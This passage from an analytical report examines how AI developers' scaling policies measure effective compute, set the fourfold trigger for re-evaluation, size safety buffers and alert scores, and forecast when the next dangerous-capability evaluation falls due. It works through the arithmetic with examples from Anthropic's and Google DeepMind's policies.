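Anthropic's 2025 policy defined effective compute more exactly than the other policies that used it. A pretrained model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model when it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times as much training compute. The fourfold trigger is reached at K = 4. Anthropic planned to track K during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might later replace effective compute with a similar metric.

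The definition compares the new model with a larger version of the baseline. Nobody has trained that larger version, so the developer has to use a scaling law to estimate how well it would have performed.

### From loss to a multiple

Anthropic's policy gives no formula for K, but one follows from the simple scaling law introduced earlier. Write R for the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the irreducible part. For models built with the baseline method,

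R = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants that the developer fits to its own training runs. Suppose the reference model used compute C₀ and has reducible loss R, and a new model has a lower reducible loss R′. The baseline method would have needed K × C₀ to do as well, so

R′ = A × (K × C₀)^(−α) = R × K^(−α)

and therefore

K = (R / R′)^(1/α)

The formula does not include the new model's own training compute, so a developer can find K without knowing how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better algorithms.

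In this example, α is 0.15 and the reference model's reducible loss is 0.50. If the new model's reducible loss is 0.40, the ratio is 1.25 and K is about 4.4, so a fourfold trigger fires. A reducible loss of 0.41 gives a K of about 3.8, too low to fire the trigger. The cutoff is a reducible loss of about 0.406.

Small errors matter because the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/α, which is nearly 7 here. An error of 1 per cent in the new model's reducible loss changes K by about 7 per cent. The constants are uncertain too. Suppose the two models' total losses are 2.40 and 2.30, and the developer estimates the irreducible part at 1.90. That gives the reducible losses of 0.50 and 0.40 in the example. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

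| Change | K | Does a 4x trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | Yes |
| New model's total loss is 2.31 | 3.8 | No |
| Irreducible loss is 1.85 | 3.8 | No |
| Irreducible loss is 1.95 | 5.3 | Yes |
| α is 0.17 | 3.7 | No |
| α is 0.13 | 5.6 | Yes |

The constants are linked, so a developer that revised its estimate of the irreducible loss would also get a new value for α. Both are hard to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mostly left irreducible loss out of its equations because its data gave such a poor estimate of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093, while an earlier team, with a different dataset and a different way of splitting up text, had found 0.154. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would mean K ≈ 11 with the first exponent and K ≈ 4.3 with the second.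 A developer therefore has to fit its own exponent on the same data that it uses to compare its models.

An auditor who checks only the new model's loss would therefore miss most of what determines K. The auditor also needs the baseline training runs, the fitted constants and their margins of error. A developer could avoid a full evaluation without falsifying a measurement, because a slightly different and equally defensible fit could bring K below 4. This would be harder if the developer fixed the constants before seeing the new model's results and treated the trigger as met whenever the plausible range for K included 4.

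### Separating hardware from algorithms

K combines growth in training compute with growth in efficiency. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. More chips, faster chips and longer training runs increase the number of operations, while better algorithms and data increase what the developer gets from each operation. If K is 4.4 and the new model used twice as many operations as the reference model, the efficiency gain is 2.2.

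The developer calculates the efficiency gain by division rather than observing it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital and use as a measure of productivity. Like any residual, the efficiency gain includes the errors in the two numbers used to calculate it.

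Google DeepMind equated a sixfold increase in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, which holds only if efficiency stays the same. When training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so six times the compute trains a model √6 ≈ 2.45 times as large. If software became twice as efficient, a developer would reach the trigger with only three times the operations, and so with a model √3 ≈ 1.7 times as large. Google DeepMind also said there was no direct relationship between effective compute and model size.

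### How fast algorithms improve

A developer can calculate K from its own loss measurements. An outsider who knows only the number of operations has to multiply it by an estimate of algorithmic progress, and a developer must do the same to forecast its next evaluation. Researchers usually express this progress as how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. A rate of 3x means a developer could match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

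The standard estimate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had enough information to use. Researchers had tested these models on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English sentences. The study began with a scaling law that has separate terms for model size and data:

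L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and E is the irreducible loss. The team replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more data. They fitted the growth rates to the results and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of roughly 1.8x to 6.3x.

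Compute grew and algorithms improved over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that real growth could be as much as nine times slower.

Wikipedia text reveals little about how well a model writes code or answers science questions, and newer benchmarks often last only a year or two before the best models reach the top of the scale. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and chose the numbers that best explained the scores. They then assumed that

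capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had built each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b had risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

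The range around this estimate is 1x to 50x, largely because the three families gave different values of k. LLaMA 2 implied a rate of 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implied 20x. The team distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no good reason to leave it out.

The same uncertainty affects a developer that measures K with benchmarks. In this model K = e^(Δ/k), where Δ is the rise in the capability number. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 when allowed to reason at length before answering. That rise of 0.25 gives K ≈ 4.4 with the average k, about 3.5 with the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, and about 8 with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12. Anthropic's own measurements may have looked quite different, since they were to test pretrained models on other data. But even with 38 benchmarks, it is unclear whether the step between these two models would have set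 off a fourfold trigger.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates much higher rates of 16x to 60x a year, including gains from post-training. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their level of capability.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
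|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend, for pretraining | About 3x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores, with the return on compute taken from LLaMA models | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Line through the most compute-efficient models, including post-training | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI | One author's best guess from the literature, including post-training | About 10x (2x to 50x) |

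MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up can take less compute than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute. This method does not by itself let a frontier developer go beyond its best model, so a rate of 60x would probably overstate how fast a frontier developer's effective compute grows at a given number of operations. The rate is more relevant to how soon a smaller developer could reproduce a dangerous capability.

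Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Other figures are closer to the 2024 estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of around 3x from a study of model prices that adjusted for cheaper hardware. These figures are similar even though their methods differ. They make a rate of a few times a year plausible, but do little to narrow it down.

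Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much for an outsider to tell whether a trigger has fired. If a developer doubles its computing operations in a year, K is 6 with algorithmic progress of 3x and 12 with 6x. Across the full range in the 2025 study, K could be anywhere from 2 to 100.

### Whether the gain depends on scale

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 both assume that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing or replacing the improvements in a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, one at a time. They also compared it with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the total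 was less than 100x, compared with the 22,000x implied by extending the 2024 estimate over about a decade.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Projecting this trend to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated total gains of 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

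If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the efficiency multiplier K depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, for a series of modern transformers each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency would grow 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series would have a constant twofold advantage.

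An outdated baseline can make a trigger fire earlier. Suppose that α is 0.10 for an old baseline method and 0.15 for the method a developer now uses. The reference model and the new model both use the current method, and the new one has four times the operations. Measured against the current method's curve, K is 4. The old method would have needed 4^(0.15/0.10) = 8 times the compute to make the same improvement, so K is 8 against the old curve. With the old baseline, a trigger set at K = 4 would fire when operations had risen about 2.5-fold. The outdated baseline is the safer mistake in this case because it leads to extra evaluations, but a developer and its auditor using different baselines could disagree by a factor of two even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

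How far to trust this finding at the frontier is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* regards it as conclusive evidence against a single efficiency multiplier. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when the developer has enough compute to exploit them. As long as compute was the limiting factor, capability would grow with the square of compute, so doubling the operations would count as a fourfold increase. The paper also allows that researchers may have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing.

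Epoch AI is more cautious. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the projections go up to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that each improvement gives the same gain at every scale, but not to calculate a correction for a frontier model.

A developer faces a similar extrapolation problem with its own curve. A fourfold step is short, but if the developer fitted the curve to much smaller models, it must first extend the curve up to the reference model and then beyond it. It can check the curve at the reference model against that model's actual loss. To check the curve beyond that point, it would have to train a larger model by the old method, which few developers would pay for.

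### Choosing the data and the tests

The text on which a developer measures loss also affects K, and so does the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers usually report loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 2,400 and the tokenizer produces 1,000 tokens, the loss is 2.40 per token. With a new tokenizer that divides the same passage into 960 tokens, the loss is 2.50 per token, even if the model predicts the passage just as well. In the earlier example, a change of 0.10 in loss corresponded to a fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

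Improvements in training data are harder to account for. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues could not separate them from improvements in algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the measured progress. The cause does not matter for a trigger if the model has really become more capable. But loss also falls when new training data merely resembles the test data more closely, and K would then rise without a matching rise in dangerous capability. K could also understate progress if the developer trained more on subjects that the test data does not cover.

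A single K can also hide uneven progress. Suppose that coding and biology both start at a reducible loss of 0.50, with α = 0.15 for each. A new model improves by the equivalent of 8x compute in coding, lowering the loss to 0.366, and 1.5x in biology, lowering it to 0.470. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.418 and K is about 3.3, so a fourfold trigger does not fire despite the large gain in coding. If coding has 80 per cent of the weight, K is about 5.5 and the trigger fires. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix, but its policy did not give the weights. Using a separate K for each subject would remove the problem but require more frequent full evaluations.

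In the combined benchmark data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the companies had aimed for different strengths. Their single measure of overall capability still predicted most scores fairly well, but they thought their benchmarks leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, so the fit offers little assurance that the measure predicts performance in biology.

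With benchmarks, the performance level researchers choose to compare also matters. An earlier study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that such results depend heavily on the target. An older method can soon reach an easy target with extra compute alone, so algorithms seem to matter little. A hard target may be almost out of the older method's reach, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

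Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between using loss and using benchmarks to calculate K. Loss makes the calculation easier, but effective compute then has much the same weakness as a plain count of operations, while appearing to measure more. Benchmark scores are closer to what a model can do in practice, but they rise less smoothly and depend on how testers prompt the model, so including worked examples in the prompt can raise the same model's K. Heim and Koessler suggest that researchers might eventually agree on a standard basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure prices.

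### Checking the figure from outside

Without such a standard, an outside auditor has to reconstruct the developer's method. An auditor with access to both models can easily measure their losses on text the developer has never seen. The baseline curve is harder to reconstruct because it is based on the developer's earlier training runs. Repeating those runs at frontier scale would be very expensive, so the auditor would mostly have to rely on the developer's records.

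Developers also have a commercial reason to keep these records private. Heim and Koessler point out that anyone who knows both a model's effective compute and its training compute can work out how much its developer's algorithms have improved. A confidential audit would limit that disclosure, but the public would still have to trust the auditor's figure for K.

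## How large should the trigger multiple be?

Once a developer can estimate K, it still has to choose the value at which it will test again. A small multiple requires more full evaluations, each of which can occupy specialist staff for about a month. If the multiple is large, the model changes more between evaluations and may cross a capability threshold before anyone tests it again.

If effective compute grows by a factor of S and the developer tests at every m-fold increase, it needs ln S / ln m rounds of testing. For a hundredfold scale-up, that is about 6.6 rounds at 2x, 3.3 at 4x and 2.6 at 6x. Raising the multiple from 2x to 4x therefore halves the number of rounds, but raising it from 4x to 6x saves less than one more.

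In its first policy, Anthropic explained that developers can easily overshoot a threshold because they train models in discrete sizes, testing partway through a run takes effort, and a serious evaluation is slow, since it probably requires fine-tuning. A developer that tests only finished models, and trains each one with sixteen times as much effective compute as the last, is using a multiple of sixteen regardless of the number in its policy.

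To limit the overshoot, Anthropic added a safety buffer by designing its tests to set off a warning at a somewhat lower level of capability than the one it was worried about. It aimed for a buffer of 6x alongside its 4x interval. If all went well, it would train a model that just set off the warning but was still below the real threshold, and then pause until the safeguards were ready.

### The buffer condition

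Let T be the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability threshold, and B the size of the buffer. The alarm should then go off at T / B. In the worst case, the last evaluation tested a model just below that point and came back negative. The developer relies on this result while three things bring the model closer to the threshold:

- Effective compute grows by the trigger multiple, m, before the next evaluation begins.
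- It grows by a further factor, g, while testing is under way.
- Better elicitation then gets more out of the same model, which is worth another factor, e.

The model can therefore reach the equivalent of (T / B) × m × g × e. For this to be no more than T, the buffer must satisfy

B ≥ m × g × e

Anthropic used B = 6 and m = 4, which leaves 1.5x for g and e together. The only reason it gave for the buffer's size was that the buffer had to exceed the interval so that training could safely continue during an evaluation, which accounts for g. Anthropic also said that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation, which is the concern behind e.

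At average growth rates, 1.5x seems to have been slightly too little. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 1.23x in a month of testing. Anthropic later estimated post-training gains at roughly threefold a year, which is about 1.32x over the three months between its scheduled tests. The buffer would have to be at least 4 × 1.23 × 1.32, or about 6.5x. With the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024, it would have to be about 8.5x.

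A large training run needs a bigger buffer. The sixteen-week run in the earlier example uses as much compute each week as the reference model used in total, so a fourfold trigger starts an evaluation after four weeks. If training continues, the model will have used eight times the reference compute when the results arrive four weeks later. If the reference model was just below the alarm, with a 6x buffer, the new model would cross the threshold at the end of week six, two weeks before the results arrive.

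| Trigger multiple | Rounds per hundredfold increase | Buffer needed if g × e = 1.5 | Buffer needed in the sixteen-week run, before any gain from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6 | 3x | 6x |
| 4x | 3.3 | 6x | 8x |
| 6x | 2.6 | 9x | 10x |

Testing more often helps less in this run than the third column suggests, because training adds the same amount of compute during the four weeks of testing whichever multiple the developer uses. With a 2x trigger, the second evaluation would be due before the first was finished. The developer would do better to speed up its tests or pause training while they run. A pause brings g down to 1 but leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, which Anthropic chose its buffer to avoid.

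The elicitation factor is harder to limit. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify a claim that an AI system is safe, concludes that developers need a large margin of safety if they rely on a model's lack of ability. Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though it is difficult to rule out that advances in scaffolding will one day make a model like it dangerous. Regular re-testing limits e to the progress made between tests while the developer controls the model, but a thief could go on improving a stolen model indefinitely.

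The buffer also has to cover errors in the tests. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may seem weaker than it is because its fine-tuning is incomplete. Anthropic committed to fine-tuning such checkpoints before testing them and relied partly on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate. Errors in K also use up the buffer. If a developer measures a fivefold increase as fourfold, the error uses 1.25x of the available 1.5x.

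### The cost of a larger buffer

A developer cannot simply choose an enormous buffer, because an early alarm is expensive. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company had to pause training if a model set off the alarm before the next level of security was ready. Staff would then work out how dangerous the model really was, and what happened next depended on their answer:

- If the alarm had gone off with more than 6x to spare and the model was not close to the threshold, they would design new tests and update the policy before training resumed.
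- If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already crossed the threshold, they would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic therefore treated 6x as a target, and a much larger buffer counted as a fault in the test.

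The buffer was also meant to protect customers from suddenly losing access to a model. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, and that the model could reach the warning threshold in dangerous-capability evaluations, it would stop offering the model to new customers. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would not usually have to withdraw the model from existing customers.

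### From a buffer to an alert score

Testers measure scores, so they need to convert a buffer in effective compute into an alert score, the test result at which the alarm goes off. To do this, they need to know how scores rise with compute. Suppose that a model's success rate p on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

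ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₁₀(C / T)

The left side is the log-odds of success, C is the model's effective compute and s is the slope. T is the threshold, the effective compute at which the success rate is 50 per cent and the log-odds are zero.

With a slope of 3, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 3 to the log-odds. A model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for a 50 per cent success rate therefore has log-odds of 3 × log₁₀(1/6) ≈ −2.3, which is a success rate of about 9 per cent. A developer that regards 50 per cent as dangerous has to act when the score reaches about 9 per cent. This alert score is very different with other slopes.

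| True slope | Correct alert score for a 6x buffer | Actual buffer if the developer sets the alert at 9 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 per cent | 36x |
| 3 | 9 per cent | 6x |
| 6 | 1 per cent | 2.4x |

The last column shows the effect of wrongly assuming a slope of 3. If the true slope is 6, the buffer is only 2.4x, which is less than a 4x interval. A model could score just under 9 per cent, grow fourfold in effective compute and be 1.6x past the threshold when the next evaluation begins. If the true slope is 1.5, the alarm goes off when effective compute is 36x below the threshold instead of 6x, so the developer may pause training or pay for safeguards long before either is necessary.

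A steep slope also makes the test more expensive. At a success rate of 1 per cent, testers need about 300 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, compared with 32 attempts at a success rate of 9 per cent. Anthropic's first policy allowed about $1,000 of inference compute for each attempt at an autonomy task, so the test could cost up to about $300,000 at the lower success rate and $32,000 at the higher one.

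Developers rarely know the slope for a dangerous capability. They would have to fit it to the scores of several models, and the fit is of little use while every model scores close to zero. By the time the scores vary enough to be useful, the newest model may already be near the alarm. Heim and Koessler think forecasts of model capabilities are probably still highly unreliable, and point to the wide disagreement among forecasters in one early attempt.

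The position of the capability threshold is also uncertain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon and so "meaningfully" increase the harm they could do. Before testing for this, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Ethics and cost may also rule out testing the whole process, so testers use substitute tasks and need to know how success on those tasks relates to success in building a weapon.

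### Anthropic's yellow line

Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test is an example of how a developer chose an alert score. The tasks were simpler than full autonomous replication, and each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and spread it to poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would probably be easy to improve. Anthropic set the alert score at passing at least half of the tasks, which it described as a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer.

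It did not show how the mark produced a buffer of 6x. If all the tasks were equally hard and the tries were independent, a model would have an even chance of passing each task when about 7 per cent of its tries succeeded. On the logistic curve with a slope of 3, a model reaches that rate about 7.5x below the point where half its tries succeed, which is reasonably close to Anthropic's target. With a slope of 6, it reaches that rate only 2.7x below that point. The true buffer would also include the gap between these tasks and full replication, which nobody had measured.

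Anthropic's staff called the alert score the "yellow line" and the capability threshold the "red line". In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team explained that a score above the yellow line meant Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and that at the red line the capability would definitely be present.

Outside readers had trouble telling the two lines apart. In an online discussion from May 2024, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader guessed that the yellow line was supposed to be at least 6x below the red one. The critic who wrote the later post objected that the first policy had used the 50 per cent mark to define the threshold itself. Another commenter compared the documents and concluded that the threshold referred to a broad class of tasks and the yellow line to five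 particular ones. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. It had either chosen a poor test or come to think, without saying so in its report, that its five tasks were very easy examples of the class. The critic accepted the correction. The distinction matters because an alarm at 50 per cent leaves no buffer if 50 per cent is the threshold itself.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

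Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would pass one of its early-warning evaluations, triggering an alarm, before the model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this approach as general practice. Because developers cannot run evaluations constantly, they choose a buffer in effective compute or months, then look for a test result that shows a model is that far from the threshold.

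Google DeepMind used 6x for both the interval and the buffer, which under the buffer condition leaves no room for growth during testing or for later elicitation. A model that narrowly failed to set off the alarm could reach the threshold just as the next evaluation began. The alternative trigger, three months of fine-tuning progress, does not solve the problem, because a model can gain from compute and fine-tuning at the same time. At the threefold yearly rate that Anthropic assumed for post-training gains, a sixfold increase in compute and three months of progress would together amount to about 7.9x, which exceeds the 6x buffer.

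The framework set 6x as the minimum buffer, so Google DeepMind could have chosen a larger one by lowering the pass conditions on its tests. After an alarm, the company could also design more precise early-warning evaluations for the relevant threshold, which would help if the original test had triggered too early. Both options would require knowing how scores rise with compute.

### Anthropic's admission about its buffer

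In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, and that staff had instead relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It also said that staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer.

The point about techniques is more serious than the lapse in one domain because it applies to every domain. Even where staff had designed a test to provide a 6x buffer, they could not be confident that it did.

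Anthropic judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future. Smooth improvement makes surprises less likely but does not guarantee a large buffer. A logistic curve with a slope of 6 is just as smooth as one with a slope of 1.5, but it gives far less warning at the same score.

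Anthropic had also sounded less sure of smooth progress a few months earlier. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described smooth scaling laws for dangerous capabilities as the ideal, but observed that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next one unusually hard to anticipate. It also acknowledged that fixing alert scores in advance helps a company resist commercial pressure to relax its standards, but that the scores may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

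The stronger argument for low risk was that the models were still far from the thresholds. The member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that testers had significantly under-elicited the models, but that this distance kept the risk of crossing a threshold low even with better elicitation. The argument is reasonable while the distance is much larger than any plausible error. It weakens with each new generation of models, and a developer that cannot measure the distance will not know when to stop relying on the argument.

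Anthropic's later policy kept the fourfold interval but replaced the first policy's target of a 6x buffer with a judgement. The testers informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round, which is roughly what m and e represent in the buffer condition. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them for judgements about risk.

### Smaller steps near a threshold

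A fixed multiple makes little sense when a model's distance from the threshold keeps changing. If a model is a factor of d below the threshold, the developer can safely let effective compute grow by at most a factor of d / (g × e) before the next evaluation. With g × e at 1.5, a model 6x below the threshold can grow fourfold, one 3x below can double, and one 1.5x below can't be trained further until it is re-evaluated.

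Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit below 4x when a model was barely below a threshold. The first policy had similarly raised the possibility of evaluating at every doubling for higher safety levels. With a 2x interval, the original 6x buffer would leave 3x for growth during testing and later elicitation, but would require twice as many rounds of evaluation.

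The provision was sensible but weak, because it was optional and Anthropic did not define "just barely below" or give a formula for the reduced limit. To use it well, the officer would need to estimate d, which Anthropic had said it could not predict with confidence.

A commenter in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being. Once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, however, the commenter said developers should test the final model before deployment instead of relying on an evaluation from the past six months and a safety buffer. The commenter admitted that this would be costly, delay releases and encourage companies to rush. Testing the final model would remove the uncertainty about how much it had changed since the last evaluation, but the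 developer would still need a buffer for later improvements in elicitation.

### No published derivation

No developer appears to have published a derivation of its multiple. Anthropic explained why its buffer was larger than its interval, but not why the interval was 4x. Google DeepMind converted its 6x into an approximate increase in model size, but did not explain why tests should be that far apart. OpenAI wanted to catch any non-trivial change in capability, which is a reason for a small multiple but not for 2x in particular.

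Outside reviewers have mostly checked whether developers committed to an interval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic, the only company to specify evaluation frequency in both time and compute, received 100 per cent on that criterion. Naver received 90 per cent, and seven of the twelve received 10 per cent or less. The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so Anthropic's score is not evidence that 4x was the right interval.

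To derive m and B properly, a developer would first set the highest chance it would accept of crossing a threshold unnoticed. It could then choose m and B to stay within that limit, given its estimates of g, e and the slope. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

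## How is the date of the next re-evaluation forecast?

A developer that tests at a set multiple needs to know roughly when the trigger will fire, because specialist testers have to be booked and new tests take time to build. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the wait is

years to the trigger = ln K / (ln g + ln a)

Here K is the trigger multiple, g is the factor by which the developer's training compute grows each year, and a is the factor by which better algorithms and data improve efficiency each year. (In the buffer condition, g stood for growth during testing.) After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of (g × a)ᵗ, and the trigger fires when this equals K. If the newest model already has more effective compute than the reference model, the developer divides K by the growth so far. For example, a model at 2x needs only another doubling to reach a 4x trigger.

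### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the most recent figure for g. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The fourfold rate in the earlier examples came from Heim and Koessler and described AI models since 2010.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used data up to May 2024, checked such growth rates against existing models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Growth of 4x a year would give a largest model of 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, between the two.

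This test was easier than a real forecast, because the growth rates came partly from data on the models being forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the largest ones. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A forecaster in 2020 could have been right, but only by giving a range whose top was nearly nine times its bottom.

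Growth could also slow. Developers have been using more and faster chips and running them for longer. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that is still partway through a very long run. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027 (confidence interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, yearly growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x.

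### The intervals that follow

The usual starting point for a is 3x a year, and Epoch AI gives a range of 2x to 6x around it. The table shows the months between triggers at these rates and at some more extreme ones.

| Yearly growth in training compute (g) | Yearly algorithmic gain (a) | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
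| 5x | 6x | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 5x | 60x | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 5x | None | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| None | 3x | 7.6 months | 15.1 months | 19.6 months |

The intervals vary much less than the estimates of a, because the formula uses logarithms. Epoch AI notes that the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the 4x trigger is reached after about 2 to 10 months across that range. Even if algorithms did not improve, compute growth alone would reach the trigger in just over ten months. If shorter runs slowed g from 5x to 3.6x, the 4x trigger would come only about a month later.

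When compute is flat, the date depends only on a, the rate of algorithmic improvement. The 4x interval is 15 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and two years if they improve twofold. But a may fall when g, the growth in compute, does. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the largest algorithmic improvements help mainly at larger scale. If so, a developer that stops scaling will also gain less from algorithms, and 15 months will be too short. However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably the reason.

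The 60x row is probably too fast for a developer at the frontier, because it uses the top of MIRI's range for how quickly others can catch up with existing capabilities. For the following year, MIRI expected about 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. That estimate would put a 4x trigger at 3.6 months, with a range of 2.4 to 7.2 months.

The value of a also has to match what the trigger measures. Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year includes gains from post-training, and it shortens the 4x interval to 4.3 months. But Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of pretrained models and used a six-month limit to cover later improvements, so using 10x to forecast its compute trigger would count those improvements twice. With the pretraining figure of 3x, the compute trigger comes due after 6.1 months, almost the same time as the six-month limit. Neither trigger would have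 been redundant, because a large training run would bring the compute trigger forward, and in a quiet period the six-month limit would still require a test.

### What the spread means for staff and tests

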